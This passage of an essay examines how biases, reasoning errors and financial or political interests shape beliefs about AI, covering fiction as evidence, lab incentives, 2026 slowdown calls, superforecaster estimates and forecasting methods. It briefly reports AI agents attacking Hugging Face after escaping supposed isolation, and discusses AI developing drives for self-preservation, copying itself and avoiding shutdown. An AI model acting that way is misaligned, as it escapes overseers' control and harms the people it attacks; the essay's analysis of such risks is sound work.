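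Critch tried to choose effects that had held up when psychologists repeated the experiments. He included optimism bias, since developers might think their own system safer than everyone else's. He also included the *mere-exposure effect*, which is people's tendency to come to like things they see often, since developers see their system every day. A review of 208 experiments had found this effect reliable. Another effect he listed was *escalation of commitment*, which means putting more effort or money into a failing plan because one has already put in so much. His evidence for this effect is the most closely related to AI, because it includes a study of software teams. He also listed *scope insensitivity*, which means responding in much the same way to problems of very different sizes, so that a million deaths may feel little worse than a thousand. Critch accepts that this could make people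 overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it.

The fifth item, the *illusion of control*, is overestimating one's own chance of success. Critch considers it extremely relevant because he fears a loss of control. According to a well-known part of the theory, simply making a choice, such as picking one's own lottery ticket, makes people feel more in control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested this in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to succeed unless it really improved their chances. The exceptions occurred because some participants already wrongly believed that the identical options were different. These results weaken one of the main reasons for expecting an illusion, but they don't show that developers judge their control correctly.

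The dispute over comparative optimism also weakens Critch's list. His argument that developers will apply these biases to dangerous AI is an inference, because the experiments he cites tested other people on other tasks. METR's 2025 trial did measure developers misjudging AI. Programmers believed that it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Their error was optimistic, but the trial doesn't show whether hope caused it. Similarly, OpenAI believed that it had isolated its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, but ordinary engineering mistakes could explain that mistaken belief as well as an illusion of control could.

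### Questions to ask about a belief

Someone can check her own belief for wishful thinking by imagining that she hopes for a different outcome, keeping the evidence the same, and seeing whether her estimate changes. She has to do this in her imagination because she can't run a controlled experiment on one person.

The most useful question a person can ask is whether equally strong evidence for a bad outcome would convince her. Suppose she is encouraged by the trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, in which patients on the highest dose improved slightly. If she would have dismissed the trial as too small and short had those patients got slightly worse, she should treat the good result with the same caution. Similarly, if she believes a company's statement that its own model is low-risk, she can ask whether she would believe a company that rated a rival's model high-risk with as little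 outside checking.

She can also test the technology assumption separately, by imagining that she dreads the result. If she gives AI a 50 per cent chance of doing all paid work by 2045 while picturing a life of leisure, she should give the same figure while picturing the loss of her income, because the evidence about what machines will be able to do is the same in both cases.

| Possible influence | Link to beliefs about AI | Question to ask |
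|---|---|---|
| Comparative optimism | Polls measure a similar pattern for jobs, but don't show an error | What would someone in my position say about their own chances? |
| Uneven updating | Inferred, mainly for personal risks | When did bad news about AI last change my estimate, and by how much? |
| Wishful thinking | Inferred, except for the Maes-Garreau law, which failed its test | What probability would I give if I dreaded this outcome? |
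| Affect heuristic | Inferred, and polls show many people expecting both benefits and risks | What harm could the same ability do? |
| Expecting others to come round | Inferred | Who has to change their mind, and why would they? |
| Familiarity and commitment among developers | Inferred | Would I trust this system if a competitor had built it? |

People can easily persuade themselves that they expected a piece of news, so it helps to write down beforehand, in numbers, how much it would change their estimate. For example, someone who believes AI will cure Alzheimer's by 2036 could write down today how far she would lower her estimate if few promising drugs were in trials by 2030. If she can't think of any result that would lower it, her belief probably doesn't rest on evidence.

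## How reasoning errors and interests keep a belief in place

A person can hold an unrealistic belief about AI without wanting it to be true. She may have made an ordinary mistake when imagining the future, or compared AI with the wrong things. Others may also encourage the belief because it brings them money or votes.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

People often imagine the future by taking the present and changing one thing. A job seeker who sees how well AI writes applications might expect to get more interviews. She is picturing herself with AI and everyone else without it. If every applicant uses AI to send ten times as many applications, and employers hold the same number of interviews, the average applicant gets no more interviews than before. Employers may also stop trusting written applications, or use AI to reject most of them unread.

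She can catch this mistake by asking who else will have the technology and how other people will respond to it. The same questions apply to pessimistic scenarios. Someone who imagines that criminals will have AI and banks won't has also changed only one thing about the world.

### Treating fiction as evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, people's first response more than half the time was to mention something like the *Terminator* films or *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he points out that these people treat the films rather like history, as if the war with the machines had happened on another planet and might happen here, even though they don't think the films are true.

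Writers choose events because they make a good story. Yudkowsky borrows Bostrom's example of a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. It would be no fun to watch, even if that ending were much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots. Hopeful stories probably have a similar bias. A loyal ship's computer suits a plot because it leaves the important decisions to the human characters, so viewers see many futures in which AI is brilliant and people are still in charge.

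A story also describes a single future in great detail, while a forecaster has to spread probability over many. Yudkowsky measures in bits the evidence needed to single out one future, with each bit halving the number of possibilities. A future as specific as *The Matrix* might take 100 bits, 98 of them just to narrow the possibilities to four. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to show that this future deserves attention at all, and someone who starts by asking whether it will happen has skipped that step.

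*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on one of Amodei's essays, jokes that Amodei's strategy relies on humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute, like Inspector Clouseau or Buffy the Vampire Slayer. Those characters pull through because their writers want them to, so their success is no reason to expect the same of humanity.

Dismissing an idea because it appears in fiction is also a mistake. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?* points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. He wrongly expected them to burn for days, but he got the general idea right. Pessimists use stories too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says AI 2027, a detailed scenario from AI Futures, is written like a thriller but made to look like science (Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*). Someone with a vivid picture of the future can set aside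 every detail she knows only from stories and see what evidence supports the rest.

### Using one word for different systems

"AI" can mean the chatbots people use today or systems that nobody has built yet, so the same person can easily say that AI will cure cancer and, a minute later, that AI only predicts text and so could never escape human control. Each statement might be true of some system, but a system able to cure cancer would have to do far more than today's chatbots. The speaker is expecting the benefits of a future system while judging its safety by the chatbots we have now.

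The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) uses the example of an old AI system to argue that nobody should act on new warnings without strong evidence. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. The article notes that GPT-2 now looks primitive and did not destroy civilisation. It is reasonable to ask for evidence, and people whose warnings keep failing deserve less trust. But OpenAI's stated fears were about misuse such as spam, not the end of civilisation, and the harmlessness of a weak system is poor evidence that a much stronger one will be harmless.

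The systems also change quickly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Replacing the word "AI" with a particular system and date makes the mistake easier to see. "The chatbot I used this morning can't escape control" is sensible, but it gives no reassurance about "a system that can run a cancer laboratory alone in 2036". The same substitution also makes it easier to see the mistake in treating a chatbot's rude answer as proof that superintelligence will be hostile.

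### Arguing that technology has always turned out well

Much of this argument is right. In 1800 about four in ten children died before age five, and now fewer than one in 25 do, largely because of better medicine, farming and sanitation. Predictions that machines would cause permanent mass unemployment have been wrong so far. Someone who knew only that an invention was new would be right to expect more good than harm from it.

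Humanity has recovered from its mistakes so far, but some of them did serious harm for a long time first. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and it damaged children's brains for decades. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. People could correct this mistake because it left them alive and able to change the law. This record of recovery is therefore reassuring about AI only if mistakes with AI also leave time to recover.

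The answer also depends on which past cases a person compares AI with.

| Comparison | Why AI might be similar | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour-saving machines, such as power looms** | AI does work that people used to do | Some workers lost their trades, but most people eventually became richer |
| **Products with hidden harms, such as leaded petrol** | Companies sell AI before anyone knows its long-term effects | They did serious harm before governments banned them |
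| **Nuclear weapons** | An accident or a hostile user could kill millions | Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but there have been close calls |
| **Meetings between peoples with very unequal technology** | Superintelligence would be far more capable than people | Often disastrous for the weaker side |

Even a perfect record can support very different estimates. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something has happened *s* times in *n* similar cases, and nothing else is known, then

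$$P(\text{it happens next time}) = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If a person counts 100 major inventions, none of which ended civilisation, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1 per cent, that the next one will. If she counts only two that plausibly could have, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, it gives 1/4. Neither figure is a good estimate for AI, because the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and people disagree about whether AI does. But changing which inventions she counts raised the answer from about 1 to 25 per cent without any new evidence.

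The nuclear optimism of the 1950s had the same two parts as many hopes about AI. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same speech, he said he expected those children to know of famine only from history and to live far longer.

Strauss was wrong about the technology. Nuclear power stations now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, but it is still metered. The fuel is cheap, but the stations are expensive to build, and electricity companies also have to pay for power lines. People who expect cheap intelligence to make everything else cheap could be making a similar mistake. Strauss was closer to right about the outcome. People do live longer and famines are much rarer, but mostly because of vaccines, antibiotics, better crops and economic growth, not cheap nuclear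 electricity. Hopes for AI in schools might also come true largely by other means.

His forecast also left out nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Even if nuclear technology counts as a success, it is unclear how much of that success was luck.

Luck is especially hard to judge when a failure would leave nobody to record it. Every civilisation that looks back on its history will find that no invention has wiped it out, whether the risk from each was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Researchers call the resulting bias the *anthropic shadow* (unrelated to the company Anthropic). The effect is complete only for disasters that kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence about the risk.

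One commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* doubts that the anthropic shadow is real, and there is a case for that view. If 100 safe planets each have a 1 per cent chance of extinction and 100 dangerous ones each have a 50 per cent chance, then on average 99 safe planets and 50 dangerous ones survive. A survivor who doesn't know which kind she lives on could reason that the probability that hers is safe has risen from 50 per cent to 99/149, or about 66 per cent. On this view, survival is evidence of safety, though not strong evidence. People who disagree say that she couldn't have found herself on a dead planet, so her survival is no evidence that her planet is safe.

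People can use better evidence without settling this dispute. Close calls and smaller accidents leave witnesses, so counting them avoids this bias. For AI, that means giving more weight to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face than to the fact that no AI has yet killed everyone.

### What people gain from optimism

Strauss also had a stake in his forecast. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because critics thought no agency could do both properly.

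AI developers have much more money at stake. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, values Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion at its November stock market listing. To justify that price, investors have to believe that AI will become very powerful and that the results will be good enough for governments to let companies sell it. They therefore have an interest in both the technology assumption and the outcome assumption. Politicians can gain by promising growth or victory over a rival. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

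Some people may also gain from making AI seem weaker than it is. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. He doesn't name them, and his own company benefits when people take AI seriously.

A forecaster's interest in the outcome doesn't show that the forecast is false or that the forecaster is lying. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, distinguishes *optimism bias*, in which forecasters deceive themselves, from *strategic misrepresentation*, in which they know the truth is worse and hide it to win approval. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and actual costs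 were 28 per cent higher on average. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their errors, so lying was the better explanation.

Selection could also explain this optimism, even if nobody is lying. If ten honest engineers estimate the cost of a bridge and the government hires the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will usually be too low. Investors may similarly back the AI founders with the boldest forecasts. People who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to join a laboratory or leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. The people who remain could be sincere and still be more optimistic, on average, than equally well-informed people elsewhere.

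To tell sincere optimism from deliberate misstatement, an outsider would need evidence of what forecasters say and do when they aren't selling anything. Internal documents that gave a later date or a higher risk than the public forecast would suggest misstatement. A forecaster who had bet her own savings on the forecast would probably be sincere, though she might still be wrong. Comparing what the same person says to different audiences also helps.

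Amodei's forecasts allow a small comparison of this kind. In September 2026, while calling for a slowdown, he wrote that AI "could" cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He was firmer in his November video for investors, when Anthropic was about to sell shares, though he kept one condition. The firmer wording fits deliberate exaggeration, but he might also have become more confident, or have spoken more loosely on camera than he writes. Anthropic's private estimates for each disease would be much better evidence.

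Amodei also has personal reasons for hope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recounts that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. Someone with that history might expect cures soon even without a commercial interest in AI.

Groups can make a view look more common than it is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Other companies then became much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the effect but notes that candidates want to seem a good fit, so they may name a practice they don't much care about, and other companies will overestimate its importance. Here the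 pressure favours safety, but candidates at a company that prized speed would have the same reason to praise speed.

thezvi also argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI in order to set a good example. This is a reason to look for support for the belief outside Anthropic, though it doesn't make the belief false.

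### Whether experts know the arguments

Some experts may be unworried because they have rarely come across the arguments for worrying. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how well they knew certain ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

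Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's thesis about intermediate goals such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew less about safety research were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 41 per cent agreed that people can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the term well or fairly well.

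Field suggests that scepticism about the risks may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the survey is too weak to show this. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so worry could cause familiarity. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was also only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The ten or so safety researchers probably produced part of the correlation, since they knew the terms and were by far the most worried group.

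Fifty-one per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of those who agreed must have accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. Participants' views also changed little after they read a short text about AI, whichever text they got. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the texts about safety should have changed more minds, although one short extract is a limited test.

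Only about 10 per cent of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and 87 reached the final third of the survey. People interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The survey's most reliable result is that many people can be experts in machine learning and know little about safety research, so citing "AI experts" in general is weak support for a belief about control. The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so they may also have something to learn from the sceptics.

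### Calls to slow down in 2026

Many developers drew attention to the risks of AI in 2026, though financial interest alone would be expected to make them play those risks down. On 28 July, 1,134 people who worked at companies building the most advanced AI published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

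The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, which is less than the letter's title suggests. OpenAI wrote in its endorsement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world may need to slow AI down "at some point in the future". Supporting this request required almost no sacrifice from the companies at the time.

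In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down now. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports. He promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But giving this access was the only step Anthropic committed to on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that evaluators let outsiders check what a company does but don't slow the company down, and that the plan for slowing down depended on other companies and governments.

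An AI company that keeps building may still believe its own warnings, so its decision to continue doesn't show that it expects a good outcome. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs to players in a game where each does better by continuing to build, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. A developer might therefore think the race is dangerous but also think that quitting on its own would change nothing.

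Warnings can also serve a company, because saying that a product could threaten the world advertises how powerful it is. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get rules that favour itself, which is known as regulatory capture (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new competitors while large companies could afford them.

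The law Amodei outlined in November answers part of this charge because, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would cover only frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. But a newcomer would still face the rules once it became good enough to compete with Anthropic. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* had raised the opposite suspicion, that he wanted companies to supervise themselves and so avoid government rules. His November proposals count against this, because they would let regulators block a model's training or release.

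His political incentives have changed too. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that voters showed their unhappiness about AI in the midterm elections, and that Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, want new laws. A company that expects regulation has a reason to help write it. Politicians can now also win votes by warning about AI.

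If self-interest could explain both reassurance and warnings, neither is strong evidence of what a company believes. Actions that could hurt the company are better evidence, because it is less likely to take them if it doesn't believe its own warnings. Amodei's September essay was a risk for Anthropic because it appeared while the company was preparing to list its shares. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks handling the sale might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. Altman gave concerns about safety as the reason OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, but the company probably gave up little by waiting, since it had already suggested that it wouldn't be ready until 2027.

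In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. This is a real sacrifice in a close race, but a limited one. Diario TI reports that Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released two new frontier models in the same month, and that its shares rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay.

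Anthropic may extend the delay. If it has not met its safety goals by January and keeps waiting while OpenAI trains a stronger model, the delay will be hard to explain as marketing. If it starts training anyway, Amodei may still believe his warnings, but they will have influenced his company less than the race did.

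## How to check for excessive pessimism and revise an estimate

Wishful thinking or a financial interest can explain why someone is hopeful about AI, but neither makes her belief false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*.

Finding that someone is biased should therefore only cancel the weight their confidence had. Suppose a reader gives a forecast a probability of 0.3 on the evidence she has seen, then raises it to 0.5 because a famous investor is so sure of it. If she learns that he would have sounded just as sure whatever the evidence, she should go back to 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 would treat his bias as evidence against the forecast. The same applies when someone sounds sure of disaster.

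### Biases towards pessimism

The news covers an AI agent that breaks into a company but not one that books a hotel correctly, so people who follow AI through the news hear about an unrepresentative sample of what it does. If companies run agents a million times a week and one run in 100,000 goes badly wrong, there will be ten incidents a week to report, even though 99.999 per cent of runs cause no trouble. Asking how many runs there were helps to correct the impression, but only partly, because a single failure could be very serious and companies may not notice every failure.

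Pessimistic forecasts can also be wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, rates as "likely false" a prediction that an AI incident would cause billions in damage or kill hundreds of people that year.

Self-selection can also increase agreement among experts on AI risk. Suppose 1,000 students read the arguments that AI could kill everyone, and 100 find them convincing. Half of those 100 go on to study the problem, along with 9 of the other 900. Of these 59 researchers, 85 per cent are convinced, compared with 10 per cent of the original students. The researchers may still be right, since they have learned more about the subject than the students who moved on. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them were convinced before they began their research.

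The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* collects examples of people who were too confident that a technology was impossible or far off. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", but a reactor first produced electricity in 1951. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. The essay suggests that Wright couldn't see how to solve the problem and mistook this for knowing that it was extremely hard. Someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should give a wide range that includes early dates as well as late ones. It is inconsistent to claim both that the future of AI is unpredictable and that superintelligence is certainly more than 50 years away.

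Readers of the essay objected that its examples are hand-picked. To show that sceptics are generally overconfident, someone would also have to count the sceptical predictions that came true, such as doubts about affordable flying cars, which still don't exist. Another reader pointed out that people can be very confident that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine. But curing most diseases by 2036 wouldn't break any law of physics, so a sceptic has to rely on weaker grounds, such as the length of drug trials, and should be less sure.

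Pessimism about AI progress can make people too relaxed about the outcome. Someone who is certain that superintelligence is a century away has little reason to worry about controlling it.

### The low risk estimates of superforecasters

One possible check for excessive pessimism about AI is to consult skilled forecasters with no career in the field. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Self-selection may have raised the worried group's estimates, because its members were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism movement. Both have long taken AI risk seriously. The table gives each group's median answers.

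| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| **AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100** | 90% | 88% |
| **AI replaces people as the main force that shapes the future** | 2450 | 2045 |
| **AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% |

The study's definitions explain some of the low figures. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI took power but left billions of people alive wouldn't count. Severe harm also included the loss of half the population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years. One sceptic in the study considered a 1 per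 cent risk high.

The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group noted that when a more intelligent species arrives, as people did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out.

The short-term results of the 2022 tournament are a poor guide to whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. Critics of the low estimates can cite the superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, predicting 0.32 million tonnes when the true figure was 0.01 million. And the participants who were most accurate on short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates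 of long-term risk.

Other successful forecasters are much more worried. *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different* compares a 25 per cent estimate of AI risk from the forecasting group Samotsvety with 2 to 2.5 per cent on the forecasting site Metaculus. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guesses that Samotsvety's members have thought about the question for longer than the tournament's superforecasters and know more about the technology, and gives these as reasons to prefer Samotsvety.

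Even splitting the difference between 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent is hard, because the answer depends on which average you use. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean is about 1.5 per cent. The sceptics' estimate is a good reason to be less sure of 20 per cent, but not a good reason to treat the risk as negligible.

### Optimism as an estimate and as a spur to effort

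People can work hard for a good outcome without thinking it likely. Häggström recalls that in 2017 he accepted one kind of optimism as rational. It meant assessing the future honestly and acting on the assumption that a good outcome may depend on what people do.

A researcher might think that her method for detecting when an AI is lying has a 10 per cent chance of working. She may be right to spend two years on it, because success would be so valuable. Acting as if it will work could help her through a bad month, and if it fails, she mostly loses her own time. It becomes a problem if she starts to believe that the method will work and tells a developer to rely on it.

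An honest estimate also helps people choose what to work on. Häggström describes a scale of how hard alignment might be, devised by Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic. It runs from trivial to impossible, and the steps between are as hard as building a steam engine, reaching the Moon, and solving one of the great open problems in mathematics. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, Olah recommends spreading probability over the whole scale and trying to narrow the range.

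Häggström once thought that Yudkowsky, who puts alignment near the hard end of the range of difficulty, should have expressed his view less confidently to avoid demoralising researchers. He changed his mind because a false consensus that the problem is easy might lead a developer to release an unsafe system that had looked safe in the laboratory.

Optimism is most dangerous when one person's decision puts other people at risk. When several companies judge separately whether a kind of system is safe to release, the most optimistic one can go ahead however cautious the others are. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares such cases to auctions, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. Likewise, a company that is alone in thinking a release is safe should become less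 confident, even if it can't find a mistake in its tests.

Caution, like recklessness, can hurt other people. Häggström considers caution less obviously catastrophic, but a patient could die because a new drug was delayed. That is a reason to estimate the risks of both, and neither estimate should depend on which attitude is more encouraging.

### Methods for correcting an estimate

Taking the outside view is one of the best-supported checks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the rules would be less useful for predicting a sudden change. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's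 forecast, which is a good reason to collect several estimates.

Choosing comparisons carefully can also help. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a method by Green and Armstrong in which experts rate how similar each past case is to the one they are forecasting. The method raised accuracy from 32 to 46 per cent when experts predicted decisions in eight conflicts. That is a small sample, and the experts were still wrong more often than right.

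Another method, which psychologists call *considering the opposite*, is to ask why one's first judgement might be wrong. *Overconfident Pessimism* cites research showing that when people give a range they are 80 per cent sure contains the true answer, it typically does so only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that this rose to nearly 60 per cent when people estimated the low end and the high end separately, because they had to think of different reasons for each. Their ranges still missed the true answer about twice as often as they expected.

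A wide range is especially useful when people don't know the relevant facts. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and a single number would hide that range. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is of this kind.

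People can also imagine that a plan has already failed and ask why, an exercise called a *premortem*. Collins, in *The premortem*, finds the academic evidence for it thin. In the 1989 experiment that supporters rely on, people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an outcome, but the experiment did not assess whether the reasons were any good. It therefore doesn't support the frequent claim that a premortem makes people 30 per cent better at identifying reasons. In a 2010 study of 178 students who assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Reducing confidence would help someone who was overconfident but make an excessive pessimist's estimate worse.

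Collins also describes a stronger test by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), who gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that used a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated as both creative and plausible. People don't always act on the risks they find, though. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) report that ten teams named an average of about 18 reasons their game might fail, but few simplified their designs.

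A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* suggests that a pessimist can reverse the exercise by imagining that the technology exists in 20 years and asking how people got it. Another commenter says they have never had a new idea this way, so it may not suit everyone.

Better evidence supports training in probability. Chang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers in a four-year forecasting tournament to receive training or not. The training, which took less than an hour a year, taught them to look for similar cases, average several predictions and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent each year. Among the trained volunteers, forecasts that relied on similar cases were more accurate.

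Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this result a rare exception, because there is little evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* also found a large effect on exercises, but it is unclear whether such training improves analysts' real work. The tournament's questions were mostly about political and economic events within the next few months, so an hour's training may not improve a forecast about AI in 2045 by as much.

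Long, organised arguments between opponents have done less to change minds. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, two groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate didn't cause all of this change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the increased attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

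The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would most change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between two typical opponents from 22.7 to only 21.5 percentage points.

The study can't show whether anyone became more accurate, because it included only 22 people and we don't yet know which group is right. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had worked with an opponent on other subjects, about 34 per cent said beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. So far the method looks more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for resolving the disagreement.

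### Carlini's forecasting exercise

Optimists and sceptics can both be overconfident. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030, such as whether they would be able to buy a robot that does laundry. Readers gave the probability of a "yes" for half of the questions, and a range they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer for the rest. Carlini offered to remind them of their answers every January until 2030, because people easily forget what they used to consider impossible.

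Before the answers were known, Carlini (2025) found in *AI forecasting retrospective* that readers had misjudged their own uncertainty. One question asked what percentage of the other participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. If readers had judged their uncertainty well, about 90 per cent of their ranges would have contained the answer, but no possible answer fell within more than half of them.

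This is possible because many of the ranges were narrow and didn't overlap. If half the readers answered 50 to 70 per cent and the other half 80 to 95, no result could fall in both ranges, so at least half of them must be wrong. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0 to 100.

Carlini found that his readers, as a group, were overconfident on every question. He sees overconfidence both in people who expect AI to put everyone out of work and in people who dismiss it as a fad. His analysis doesn't show which readers were overconfident, and some of their narrow ranges may turn out to be right. The readers also chose to take part, so other people might do better or worse.

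Checked forecasts of AI progress have missed in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the project's own scenario had predicted. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast that already looked too low by early March. The forecast was for the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year.

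### One belief from start to finish

A woman whose mother has Alzheimer's disease hopes that AI will soon cure it and that other families won't have to go through what hers did. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

She begins by making the hope testable. Her technology assumption (T) is that by the end of 2036, regulators in the United States, the European Union or Japan will have approved a treatment, designed with the help of AI, that stops Alzheimer's from getting worse in most patients. Her outcome assumption (O) is that by the end of 2041, more than half the people with Alzheimer's in her country will be receiving it. Her immediate guess at the probability of the whole belief is 0.6.

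Next she takes the outside view of T. Suppose she finds 40 old forecasts that a major disease would have a cure within ten years, of which only two came true. That suggests starting at 0.05. But those forecasters didn't have today's AI, which has often progressed faster than people expected, so she raises her estimate to 0.15.

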